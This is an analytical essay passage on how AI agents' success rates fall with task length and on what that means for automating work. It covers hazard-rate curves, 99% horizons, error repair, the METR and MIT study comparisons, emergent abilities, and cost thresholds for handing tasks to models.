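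$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. A model that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. A model with an eight-hour time horizon is therefore less likely to finish a 16-hour task, even if it can work through it as two eight-hour tasks in a row, because both have to go well.

The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about 1/7, the 99% horizon is about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise. He judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. If horizons doubled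 every seven months, as METR estimated at the time, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

Human results didn't fit a constant hazard rate as well. The people in METR's data succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12-hour tasks, well above what a constant rate predicts. Ord suggested that people might be better at going back to fix a failed part of a task, though he pointed out that mixing people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

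In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change over the course of a task:

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{k}}$$

If the shape parameter *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. The other parameter, *λ*, scales the curve to longer or shorter tasks. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for humans.

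In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord retracted his earlier view and wrote that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He describes the models' values of *k* as clustering around 0.6, though Hamilton's range for the leading models extended to 0.9. As models improved over the years, *k* hardly changed and nearly all the improvement came from *λ*, so newer models succeeded at longer tasks while their curves kept nearly the same shape.

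Ord was puzzled that the estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's *k* was similar to other models', because a lower *k* would have perfectly explained the wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. His best guess was that there are too few data on any one model to estimate its *k* precisely.

### How long is a 99% horizon?

For a Weibull curve, the 99% horizon depends on the 50% horizon *h* and on *k*:

$$t_{99} = h\left(\frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k} \approx h \times 0.0145^{\,1/k}$$

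A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, about the same as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes if *k* were 1 and about 37 seconds if *k* were 0.6. But on a 48-hour task, the model would do better with the lower *k*, succeeding 20% of the time instead of 6%.

A person with the same 12-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.37 would have a 99% horizon of half a second. That is an absurd description of skilled workers, and a reason not to extend these curves far beyond the data they were fitted to.

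The estimated 99% horizon also depends on the choice of curve. Hamilton found that METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the two did about equally well when METR tested a range of curves by predicting the results on each family of related tasks from the results on the others. But according to Ord, the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long with the Weibull curve as with the log-logistic one.

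The table below shows how this can happen. All three curves describe a model with a 12-hour horizon, and the values of *k* and METR's slope *β* are illustrative.

| Curve | 10-minute task | 45-minute task | 3-hour task | 48-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (*k* = 1) | 99% | 96% | 84% | 6% | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 95% | 88% | 74% | 20% | 37 seconds |
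| Log-logistic, *β* = 1 | 99% | 94% | 80% | 20% | 7 minutes |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are never more than about seven percentage points apart on these tasks, but their 99% horizons differ twelvefold. The Weibull curve falls faster on very long tasks, so it needs a low *k* to match the successes that models have there. With *k* that low, making a task ten times shorter cuts the failure rate only by a factor of four once failures are rare, compared with a factor of ten on this log-logistic curve. The Weibull curve therefore reaches a 1% failure rate only on much shorter tasks.

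Only results on short tasks could show which curve is right, and the two curves' predictions differ little there. If a model tried 30 ten-minute tasks once each, the Weibull curve would predict one or two failures and the log-logistic curve would predict none or one, so a single faulty task could change which curve fits better. Running each task eight times would provide much less information than running eight times as many different tasks once each, because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined repeated runs by 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model either passed every run of a task or failed every run, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

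Even with the log-logistic curve, the 99% horizon is uncertain because it depends heavily on the slope. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, about that of Claude Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is 20 seconds instead of 7 minutes. The slope depends on a handful of failures on easy tasks. METR tried capping success at 99.5% in its curve, based on research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. Someone who fails trivial tasks once in 100 attempts would succeed less than 99% of the time on anything harder.

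The evidence on long tasks is also thin. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. A later METR analysis found that about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. These errors put results at the wrong points on the curve, which tends to make success appear to fall more gradually than it does as tasks get longer. Some of the shallow slope may therefore come from errors in the estimated task lengths and not from the models.

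Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". If a claim that a model can or can't do an hour's work with 99% reliability rests on extrapolating METR's curve, it depends mostly on which type of curve is chosen.

### Falling hazard rates or a mixture of tasks?

METR's data compare short tasks with long ones and don't follow a single task from beginning to end. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall when it doesn't, so a *k* below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

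Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on the harder half of all tasks and ten hours on the easier half, with a constant hazard rate in each group. On one-hour tasks it succeeds 50% of the time in the hard group and 93% in the easy group, or 72% overall. On two-hour tasks it succeeds 56% of the time overall. From the averages alone, the model appears to have a 28% chance of failing in the first hour and, if it survives, a 22% chance of failing in the second. The apparent chance of failure drops to 7% by the eleventh hour, even though the hazard rate stays constant within every task, because nearly all the successes on tasks that long come from the easy group.

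Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves a general version of it in a November preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with a *k* of 1 or less, could come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising hazard rate. So however precisely METR measured such a curve, the measurement couldn't show that the hazard rate falls within a task.

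Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether hazard rates change within tasks. In the example above, the model succeeds twice in a row on a one-hour task 56% of the time, exactly as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. The two rates match because each task's hazard rate is constant, whatever the mixture of tasks. If hazard rates fell within tasks, a model that got through the first hour of a two-hour task would be less likely to fail in the second. Two successes on a one-hour task would then be rarer than one success on a two-hour task, and only as common as one success on a task longer than two hours. If hazard rates rose, the matching task would be shorter than two hours.

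Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model, but did find evidence of a rising one for the five strongest models in METR's original data. For these models, Zhao typically estimated that succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task only 1.3 times as long. In METR's newer data, the result depended on how task lengths were determined. It disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

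This evidence is provisional. Zhao is the sole author, discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and lists several assumptions that can't be checked with the data. One is that the difficulty of tasks, relative to their length, has the same distribution at every length. Another is that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer task. If it doesn't, the results might only mean that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a human needs. The proof about the curves is more certain than the estimates, and it alone undercuts the main reason for thinking that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

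Another problem with treating human minutes as equal steps is that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute tasks, according to estimates by Nguyen and Fithian. Under a constant hazard rate, a model with a half-life of ten minutes would succeed at 87% of 2-minute tasks and 12.5% of 30-minute tasks. The gap in METR's data is much smaller. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with far less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

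An experiment that varies the length of one task, such as the running sum, avoids these difficulties. In that experiment, the models that answered without reasoning did become more likely to err as they went on. But adding numbers is very different from repairing software, and nobody has yet published a comparable test in which agents attempt the same realistic task at several lengths, many times each.

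### What repairing errors does to the formula

The compounding formula treats every error as fatal. Suppose instead that a model makes an error at a fraction *e* of its steps, but finds and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm. Only the remaining errors count:

$$P(n) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^{n}$$

A model with 99% step accuracy that repairs 90% of its errors makes a fatal error on only 0.1% of its steps. It has a 50% chance of finishing a 693-step task, the same as a model with 99.9% step accuracy that repairs none of its errors. A user who reviews its work will still see an error in one step out of a hundred, and could easily underestimate what it can finish.

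Checking can also add errors, because a model can "correct" a step that was right. If the same model also spoils 0.5% of its correct steps, its fatal errors rise from 0.1% to about 0.6% of steps, and the length falls from 693 steps to 116, which is still more than the 69 it would finish without checking. If it spoiled 1% of its correct steps, checking would cause more errors than it fixed.

Repair also doesn't have to happen at every step. A job of 100 steps at 99% step accuracy succeeds 37% of the time when done in one go. Suppose instead that the job is divided into ten blocks of ten steps, with a test after each block and one fresh attempt at any block that fails. Each block then succeeds 90% of the time on the first attempt and 99% within two, so the whole job succeeds 91% of the time. This takes about 10% more steps on average, plus the tests. Programmers often have tests they can run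 after each part of a job, but someone writing a legal opinion usually doesn't.

This calculation assumes that the tests catch every failure and that a second attempt has as good a chance as the first. Puzzle experiments in *LEAD* (2026) show how being unable to recover from a bad step can limit a model. Dividing a long puzzle into small parts was essential, but strict division had a limit, which the paper calls the no-recovery bottleneck. In Checkers Jumping, a player swaps two rows of counters by sliding and jumping them. OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't get beyond 11 counters a side with strict division, but reached 13 with the paper's method. In the standard puzzle, that raises the minimum number of moves from 143 to 195.

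Repeated attempts help less when a model fails for the same reason each time. If a model has a 50% chance of success on every task, its attempts are independent, and a test reliably identifies any success, it will complete 87.5% of the tasks within three attempts. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the others, it will complete only 50%. Every run had the same result in 83% of cases, which suggests that METR's tasks are often closer to the second situation, so a model that fails one of them may need a new ability more than another try.

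## Does AI take over tasks suddenly or by degrees?

For a given pace of growth in time horizons, how abruptly models take over tasks depends on how steeply their success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, a model succeeds at nearly all short tasks and fails at nearly all long ones, with a narrow range of lengths in between. As models improve, that range moves towards longer tasks, and tasks of a given length go from mostly failed to mostly done within a few model generations. If the success rate falls gradually, a model has a middling success rate at almost every length, and each new model raises those rates a little.

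*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, calls the sudden pattern a crashing wave and the gradual one a rising tide. It found a rising tide across most occupations, while METR's software tasks look more like a crashing wave.

The table below compares two made-up models that both succeed at half of all one-hour tasks today. The steep curve has the average slope that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives for METR's tasks, about 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length. Its horizon doubles every four months. The flat curve has the slope and yearly improvement that the MIT study found.

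| Time a human needs | Steep curve today | Steep curve in two years | Flat curve today | Flat curve in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 83% | 99% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 97% | 50% | 69% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 86% | 44% | 64% |
| 40 hours | 4% | 60% | 39% | 60% |

The steep model's success rate on 40-hour tasks rises from 4% to 60%, while the flat model's rises from 39% to 60%. Someone whose work consists of eight-hour tasks would see the steep model go from completing one in seven to six in seven. The flat model would gain about 20 percentage points at every task length, so no group of workers would see a much bigger change than any other.

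### The MIT study of over 6,000 tasks

The MIT researchers started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 tasks, out of 18,786, on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks. In one, a restaurant's payment system has failed and a waiter has to write three separate bills for a table of five. In another, a training specialist has to design a nine-month programme for promising junior staff.

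The July 2026 version of the paper covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with five models answering each example. US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without knowing that AI had written them. The workers also estimated how long each example would take a person, and half of the estimates were 2.75 hours or more.

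The ratings run from 1 to 9 and reflect how a manager would see the answer. An answer rated 4 to 6 is useful but needs editing, so it counts as assistance. An answer rated 7 or more is usable without edits, and the researchers treat 7 as the threshold for automation. An answer rated 7 meets the minimum requirements, one rated 8 matches the work of an average worker, and one rated 9 is better than that.

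Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Success depended only weakly on how long a task takes a human. A tenfold increase in that time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, equivalent to a drop of 6.6 percentage points from the average success rate of 60%. On the fitted curve, models succeed at about 70% of five-minute tasks and 53% of 40-hour tasks. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data in the same way, the log-odds fell by 1.08 per tenfold increase, four times as much.

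The slope was steepest in personal care and service, at −0.39, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in 11 of the 22 occupational groups. Some of those 11 groups had few ratings, though. Legal work, which had the lowest success rate at just under 50%, had only 600, too few to rule out a slope as steep as the overall average.

Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. The curve rose but its slope barely changed, from −0.27 for the best models of 2023 and 2024 to −0.28 for those of 2025. Larger models had a clear advantage over smaller ones on short tasks, but it shrank as tasks got longer.

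Progress was gradual but fast. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task. If the trend continued, by 2030 the best models would produce minimally sufficient answers 88% to 97% of the time on most tasks in the study. For answers better than an average worker's, the projection is 78% to 91%.

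Mertens and colleagues describe these projections as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may become too expensive to sustain and algorithms may improve more slowly. The trend is also based on little more than a year of models, and the projection covers a period several times longer.

### How long does a task take to go from 10% to 90%?

The two slopes allow a rough comparison of speed. The figures below are calculated from published numbers, but neither METR nor Mertens and colleagues report them.

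Success rates of 10% and 90% are about 4.4 apart in log-odds. At METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of the time horizon, a task's success rate rises from 10% to 90% in about 7.3 doublings (4.4 / 0.6). If the horizon doubles every four months, this takes about 29 months.

In the MIT data, the best models gained 0.41 log-odds a year at any given task length. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% would take nearly 11 years. (Using the rounded success rates of 60% and 70% instead gives a gain of about 0.35 a year, and about 12 years.)

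OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on real research tasks inside the company rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are gains of 1.0 and 1.3 log-odds.

| Basis of the calculation | Log-odds gained per year | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's average slope, horizon doubling every 89 days | 2.5 | 21 months |
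| METR's average slope, doubling every 4 months | 1.8 | 29 months |
| METR's average slope, doubling every 7 months | 1.0 | 51 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 2 to 4 hours | 1.8 | 29 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 4 to 8 hours | 2.2 | 24 months |
| Mertens and colleagues' best models | 0.41 | 10.7 years |

METR's 89-day estimate covers the period since 2024 and uses its updated tasks, while its original seven-month estimate covers the period since 2019. The slope is uncertain too. The MIT refit of METR's data works out to only 0.33 log-odds per doubling, about half of METR's own average. Pooling may explain part of the difference, because a single curve fitted to weak and strong models together is flatter than each model's own curve. With a slope of 0.33 and a doubling time of four months, the transition would take four and a half years, still less than half the MIT figure.

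OpenAI's figures agree surprisingly well with METR's, but they are a company's estimates of its own product at two points in time. If researchers gave the agents more suitable work in October than in March, better models don't account for all of the gain.

Even METR's slope doesn't imply that AI takes over tasks overnight. Two and a half years is a short time to retrain for another occupation, but long enough for workers and employers to see the change coming if they measure it. The MIT figure of nearly 11 years assumes a starting success rate of 10%, but hardly any tasks in that study start that low. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models' fitted success rates ranged from 44% on some of the longest tasks to 67% on some of the shortest. A task of median length started at 57% and would reach 90% in less than five years.

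### Why the doubling time can mislead

The length of task that the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months in the MIT study, compared with every four months in METR's. But success rates at any given task length, measured in log-odds, rose less than a quarter as fast in the MIT study as in METR's.

Both can be true because, when the success curve is nearly flat, a small improvement at every task length greatly extends the 50% horizon, the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose a new model adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success at every length, which raises a 50% success rate to 52.5%. With METR's average slope, this lengthens the horizon by 12%. With the MIT slope of about 0.08 per doubling of task length, it makes the horizon 2.3 times as long. With a slope of 0.01, it would make the horizon about 1,000 times as long, although users would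 barely notice the difference.

Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. In its own comparisons between fields, METR similarly leaves a test out of its main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25 log-odds per doubling, because it considers the link between human time and success too weak for a time horizon to mean much. The MIT slope is well below 0.25.

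METR left out Video-MME, a test that asks models questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores would give it a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR suspects that length matters so little because a question takes about the same number of steps to answer however long the video is. Price was also a poor guide to difficulty in a test made from freelance programming jobs. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with how much the client had paid for the job.

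### Why is the MIT curve so much flatter than METR's?

Mertens and colleagues at MIT examine several possible explanations for the steepness of METR's curve. One is that METR's data include tasks that take a person only seconds, on which AI is nearly certain to succeed. But when they removed the shortest tasks, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99.

A more serious concern is that errors in the time estimates would flatten a curve. The MIT study relies on workers' estimates of how long tasks would take, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks. To test this explanation, the researchers started from METR's slope and added random errors to the durations. The slope fell to −0.27 only when the typical error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large. Pooling models of different ability doesn't explain the gap either, since the curves of individual models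 in the MIT data are also flat, with few exceptions.

They find it more plausible that the kind of work matters. METR's tasks tend to have a definite right answer, such as finding a subtle bug, while many of the MIT tasks are open-ended and draw on a wider mix of knowledge.

The study's results suggest that the slope depends little on the subject of the work. In computer and mathematical occupations, the closest match to METR's tasks, the slope was −0.29, almost the same as the overall average. The OpenAI figures are also evidence against the idea that steep curves only appear on artificial tests. When the length of its research tasks doubled from 2–4 hours to 4–8 hours, the log-odds of success fell by 0.7 in March and 0.5 in October, close to METR's 0.6.

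In METR's longer tasks and OpenAI's, an agent works through many steps and runs programs along the way, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In the MIT study, by contrast, a model received all the necessary information in a prompt of about 150 words and wrote a single answer of up to 700 words.

This format can turn a long task into a short one. "Train people in computer system use" became a request to design a training session, and a good answer was an outline of it. The leadership programme would take a specialist about a week, but the model only had to describe its design. A model may need about as many steps to write 700 words for a week-long task as for an hour-long one. That would flatten the curve, for the same reason that the length of a video hardly matters in Video-MME. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could have had the opposite effect by making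 answers to long tasks too thin. They doubt that it had much influence, since 84% of the answers were under 600 words. But short answers to week-long tasks are also consistent with the models describing the work instead of doing it.

The raters are another source of error. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and contradictory responses. Nearly every answer had only one rater, so the study can't measure how often experienced workers would disagree about the same answer.

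Arbitrary ratings flatten the curve of success rate against task length, and the test with errors in the durations doesn't account for them. Suppose models succeed at 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, but a third of the ratings are arbitrary, with 60% of answers passing regardless of quality. The measured success rates would be 80% and 40%, and the gap in log-odds would shrink by about 40%. But about 70% of the ratings would have to be arbitrary to shrink the gap by a factor of four. That is hard to believe after so much screening, so noise is probably only part of the explanation.

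Screening for suitable tasks mostly affects how high the curve sits. The researchers excluded more than a third of O*NET tasks at the start and used GPT-5 to check that a text answer could complete each example. The 60% success rate is therefore an average over tasks that suit a language model, and it applies when somebody has already gathered the information the model needs.

The flat curve is fairly good evidence about writing, planning and giving advice in text, where models already do much of the work on tasks of every length and are improving steadily. METR's steeper curve is a better guide to tasks that an agent must complete in many dependent steps. Many occupations include both kinds of work. For example, models might get slightly better each year at drafting an IT trainer's session plans, but go from almost always failing to set up 25 employees' accounts to doing it reliably within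 two or three years.

### A gradual average can hide sudden changes

A success-duration curve averages over many tasks of the same length, so it doesn't show how any single task changes. Suppose one model has a 60% success rate on 100 different one-hour tasks, and its successor has a 70% success rate. The successor may be slightly more likely to succeed at each task. Or the first model may have always succeeded at 60 tasks and always failed at the other 40, and the successor now always succeeds at ten of those 40. The curve rises by the same amount in both cases, but in the second, ten tasks go from impossible to automated in a single release.

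Nguyen and Fithian found that a model usually passes either every run of a METR task or none. The MIT study can't show whether the same is true of its tasks, because each model answered each example only once.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that gradual automation makes individual workers less likely to be blindsided. This is reasonable for someone with a varied job, whose many tasks would change at different times, but less reassuring for someone who does one narrow task all day. AI could suddenly take over the work of a translator of product labels, for example, even if the average across 6,000 tasks changes gradually.

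### Do abilities appear abruptly?

Researchers also dispute whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. According to the summary of this definition in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models typically perform no better than chance until they reach a certain size or amount of training computation, and then do much better. Multi-step reasoning was one example. If abilities that matter for work appear this way, tests on today's models could give little warning of what the next ones will do.

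Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a model has to copy a ten-digit bank account number from a poor scan, and a test gives a point only if all ten digits are right. By the compounding formula, the score is the per-digit accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per digit | Account numbers entirely correct |
|---|---|
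| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When only fully correct answers count, the model appears to learn almost nothing as its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70%, then appears to acquire the ability all at once between 80% and 99%. Counting correct digits instead would show that the model improved steadily throughout.

A pass mark can also make gradual improvement look sudden, even without compounding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises evenly with the logarithm of a model's size. If a test reports only whether the score is above a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses it.

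Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, and found mostly smooth curves. But they acknowledged that some jumps could be real and encouraged researchers to look for changes inside the models, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

Researchers have since found jumps that remain under finer-grained scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tested models at intermediate stages of training on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers compared accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only after the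 pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, had fallen below a certain level. A forecaster who tracked this loss might therefore know when to expect a jump, at least for abilities whose threshold is already known.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes further evidence from Gu and colleagues, who trained models on web pages mixed with invented biographies and measured how well the models learned the facts in the biographies. The models began learning abruptly at a certain size, and also at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. The jumps remained when the researchers measured the models' loss on unseen text, which has no pass mark. The survey also cites work in which training runs that differed only in their random starting point split into two groups, even on smoother measures. An average over such runs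 could look gradual although each run either acquired the ability or didn't, like the average over tasks in the previous example.

Other researchers question whether the abilities themselves are new. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, or picking up a task from examples in the prompt. If they are right, a model that suddenly passes a reasoning test may mainly have become better at working out what the examples require.

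Schaeffer and colleagues were right that all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, so any claim of a sudden new ability should first be checked with a different measure. Some jumps still appear after that check, but they concern exam questions, invented biographies and the behaviour of small models. Those are much smaller changes than suddenly becoming able to do an accountant's job.

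### When only a perfect answer counts

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice, because partly correct work can be worthless. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit either bounces or goes to a stranger. A payments office that tested each new model would see no usable results for years and then a rapid change. That impression would be accurate, since the office can only use fully correct numbers, but a researcher who wants to predict the change should count correct digits.

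The restaurant bills in the MIT study are a less tidy example. Two of the three bills were supposed to split a plate of calamari, reduced from $12 to $6, so each should have included $3, but one model charged $6 on both. It applied the right tax rates, left out the free nachos and deducted a gift card correctly, but those two bills each came out $3.24 too high. The answer would have received close to full marks if scored by the share of correct entries. The worker who rated it noted factual errors, and the researchers present it as an example of a bad response. A restaurant manager would probably agree, because two groups of customers would have paid too much.

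Partial credit makes more sense for a training plan. If a draft covers seven of nine topics well, a trainer can add the other two and still save most of the time needed to write the plan. Scores that give partial credit are therefore often better for measuring how much a model helps people, and all-or-nothing scores for measuring whether it can do the task alone. Because errors cost money, a slight improvement in a model can also lead an employer to switch to it suddenly.

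All-or-nothing scoring doesn't make progress look sudden across a wide range of work, though. The MIT study counted answers as passing only if they were usable without edits, and the share that passed still rose gradually. Raising the pass mark didn't make the curve steeper either. The slope was −0.26 when answers had to be at least as good as an average worker's and −0.21 when they had to be better. Each task may have its own threshold, but models reach those thresholds at different times, so an economy with thousands of tasks can change steadily even if some people see their own work change all at once.

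## How few mistakes must a system make before work is handed to it?

How low the error rate must be depends on what a mistake in the task costs and how easily someone can catch it. An employer saves money by handing a task to a model if the model's attempt, the checking, the redone work and the errors that slip through cost less in total than a person's work and the errors that person would make.

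Suppose a person does the task for a cost of *H* and the model attempts it for *m*. Someone checks the model's result at a cost of *c*. The model gets a share *e* of its tasks wrong. The check catches a share *d* of those errors, and a person then redoes the task for *H*. Every error that slips through costs *L*. People get a share *e*ₕ of these tasks wrong, and nobody checks their work. Handing over the task saves money if:

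$$m + c + e\,d\,H + e(1-d)\,L \;<\; H + e_h L$$

If nobody checks the model's work either, this becomes:

$$e \;<\; e_h + \frac{H-m}{L}$$

A model that costs less than a person can therefore make more errors and still be worth using. Its error rate can exceed the person's by as much as the saving per task divided by the cost of an error. As errors become more expensive, this margin shrinks and the highest acceptable error rate approaches the person's own, which is above zero unless the person makes no errors.

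The table applies the condition to two tasks on which the model has the same 5% error rate. The prices are made up, with people's time at $60 an hour.

| | Draft reply to a customer | Regulatory filing |
|---|---|---|
| Person does the task | 30 minutes, $30 | 3 hours, $180 |
| Model's attempt | $0.50 | $3 |
| Check | 2 minutes, $2, catches 90% of errors | 2 hours, $120, catches 50% of errors |
| Cost of an uncaught error | $100 | $10,000 |
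| Person's error rate per task | 2% | 1% |
| Expected total, person | $32 | $280 |
| Expected total, model with check | $4.35 | $377.50 |
| Expected total, model without check | $5.50 | $503 |
| Highest error rate at which the model is cheaper | about 80% | about 3.1% |

The model is already far better than it needs to be for the drafts, since a person can spot a bad one in two minutes and write another. In the filing, a careful reader catches only half of the errors, and the rest surface months later when a regulator asks about them. A 5% error rate is too high for the filing, even if someone checks it first.

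Quick checks can also miss the most serious errors. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay on Substack, describes SusVibes, a test of 200 programming tasks where a careless solution creates a security weakness. The best system, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Fable 5, wrote working code 72.6% of the time but secure code only 29% of the time. A programmer who only checked that the code worked would have accepted a lot of insecure code.

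Some work has no natural end, such as making a program faster. For such work, METR proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, though it calls the figure very uncertain. The agents worked without human help, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken.

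### From steady improvement to a sudden switch

Suppose the model's error rate on the regulatory filing starts at 5% and halves every year. For the first eight months, the employer has no reason to change anything. At 3.1%, it becomes cheaper to have the model prepare the filing and a person check it, which cuts human time from three hours to about two. Four months later, at 2.4%, the check costs more than the errors it prevents, and human time falls to zero. The model improves at the same pace throughout, but nearly all the human work disappears within four months.

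A real firm would probably switch later, because it would save nothing at the threshold itself and changing a routine costs money. Waiting for a bigger saving delays the switch but doesn't make it more gradual.

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in his essay "Horses" (2025) that AI will improve steadily but replace people suddenly. Steam engines improved steadily for two centuries, he writes, and for most of that time horses were unaffected. Then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, and within ten years grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against computers to losing 90%. Jones also describes a sudden change in his own work. In 2024, he and other experienced staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new hires. Six months after Claude became good enough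 to answer some of them, he was getting 80% fewer questions.

The first two examples are less sudden than the essay suggests. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 26 million horses and mules on farms in the 1910s, 19 million in 1930, under 8 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1960. The number fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950, and the full 90% fall took more than 40 years. In chess, a gain of 50 Elo points a year would take about 15 years, rather than ten, to turn a 90% score into a 10% one.

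A farmer who bought a tractor could sell his horses within a season, but farmers made the switch in different years because their farms differed in size, soil and access to credit. Office work could follow the same pattern, with each firm switching to AI abruptly while the total number of firms using it rises steadily. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, each hands work to AI once the error rate falls to that firm's threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 8% and 0.5%. If the error rate halves every year, it takes four years to cross that range, and about 250 firms switch each year.

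The total would also jump if many firms had similar thresholds, perhaps because they share a regulator or software supplier. If 800 of the 1,000 firms had thresholds between 2% and 3%, they would all switch within seven months. Jones's questions were an extreme case, since they all came from one company, and a new hire who got a poor answer could still ask a colleague.

### Why predictable errors cost less

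Suppose the model still gets 5 of every 100 filings wrong, but all five errors occur among the 20 filings that include foreign income. The firm can give those 20 to people and the other 80 to the model, for a total cost of $5,840, compared with $28,000 if people do all 100. If the same five errors could occur in any filing, the firm would save nothing by using the model, because at a 5% error rate it costs less to have people do all 100.

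A firm can learn from experience which kinds of task go wrong, or it can rely on the model's warnings. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton examined both possibilities. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures.

- Consistency: whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
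- Robustness: how much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

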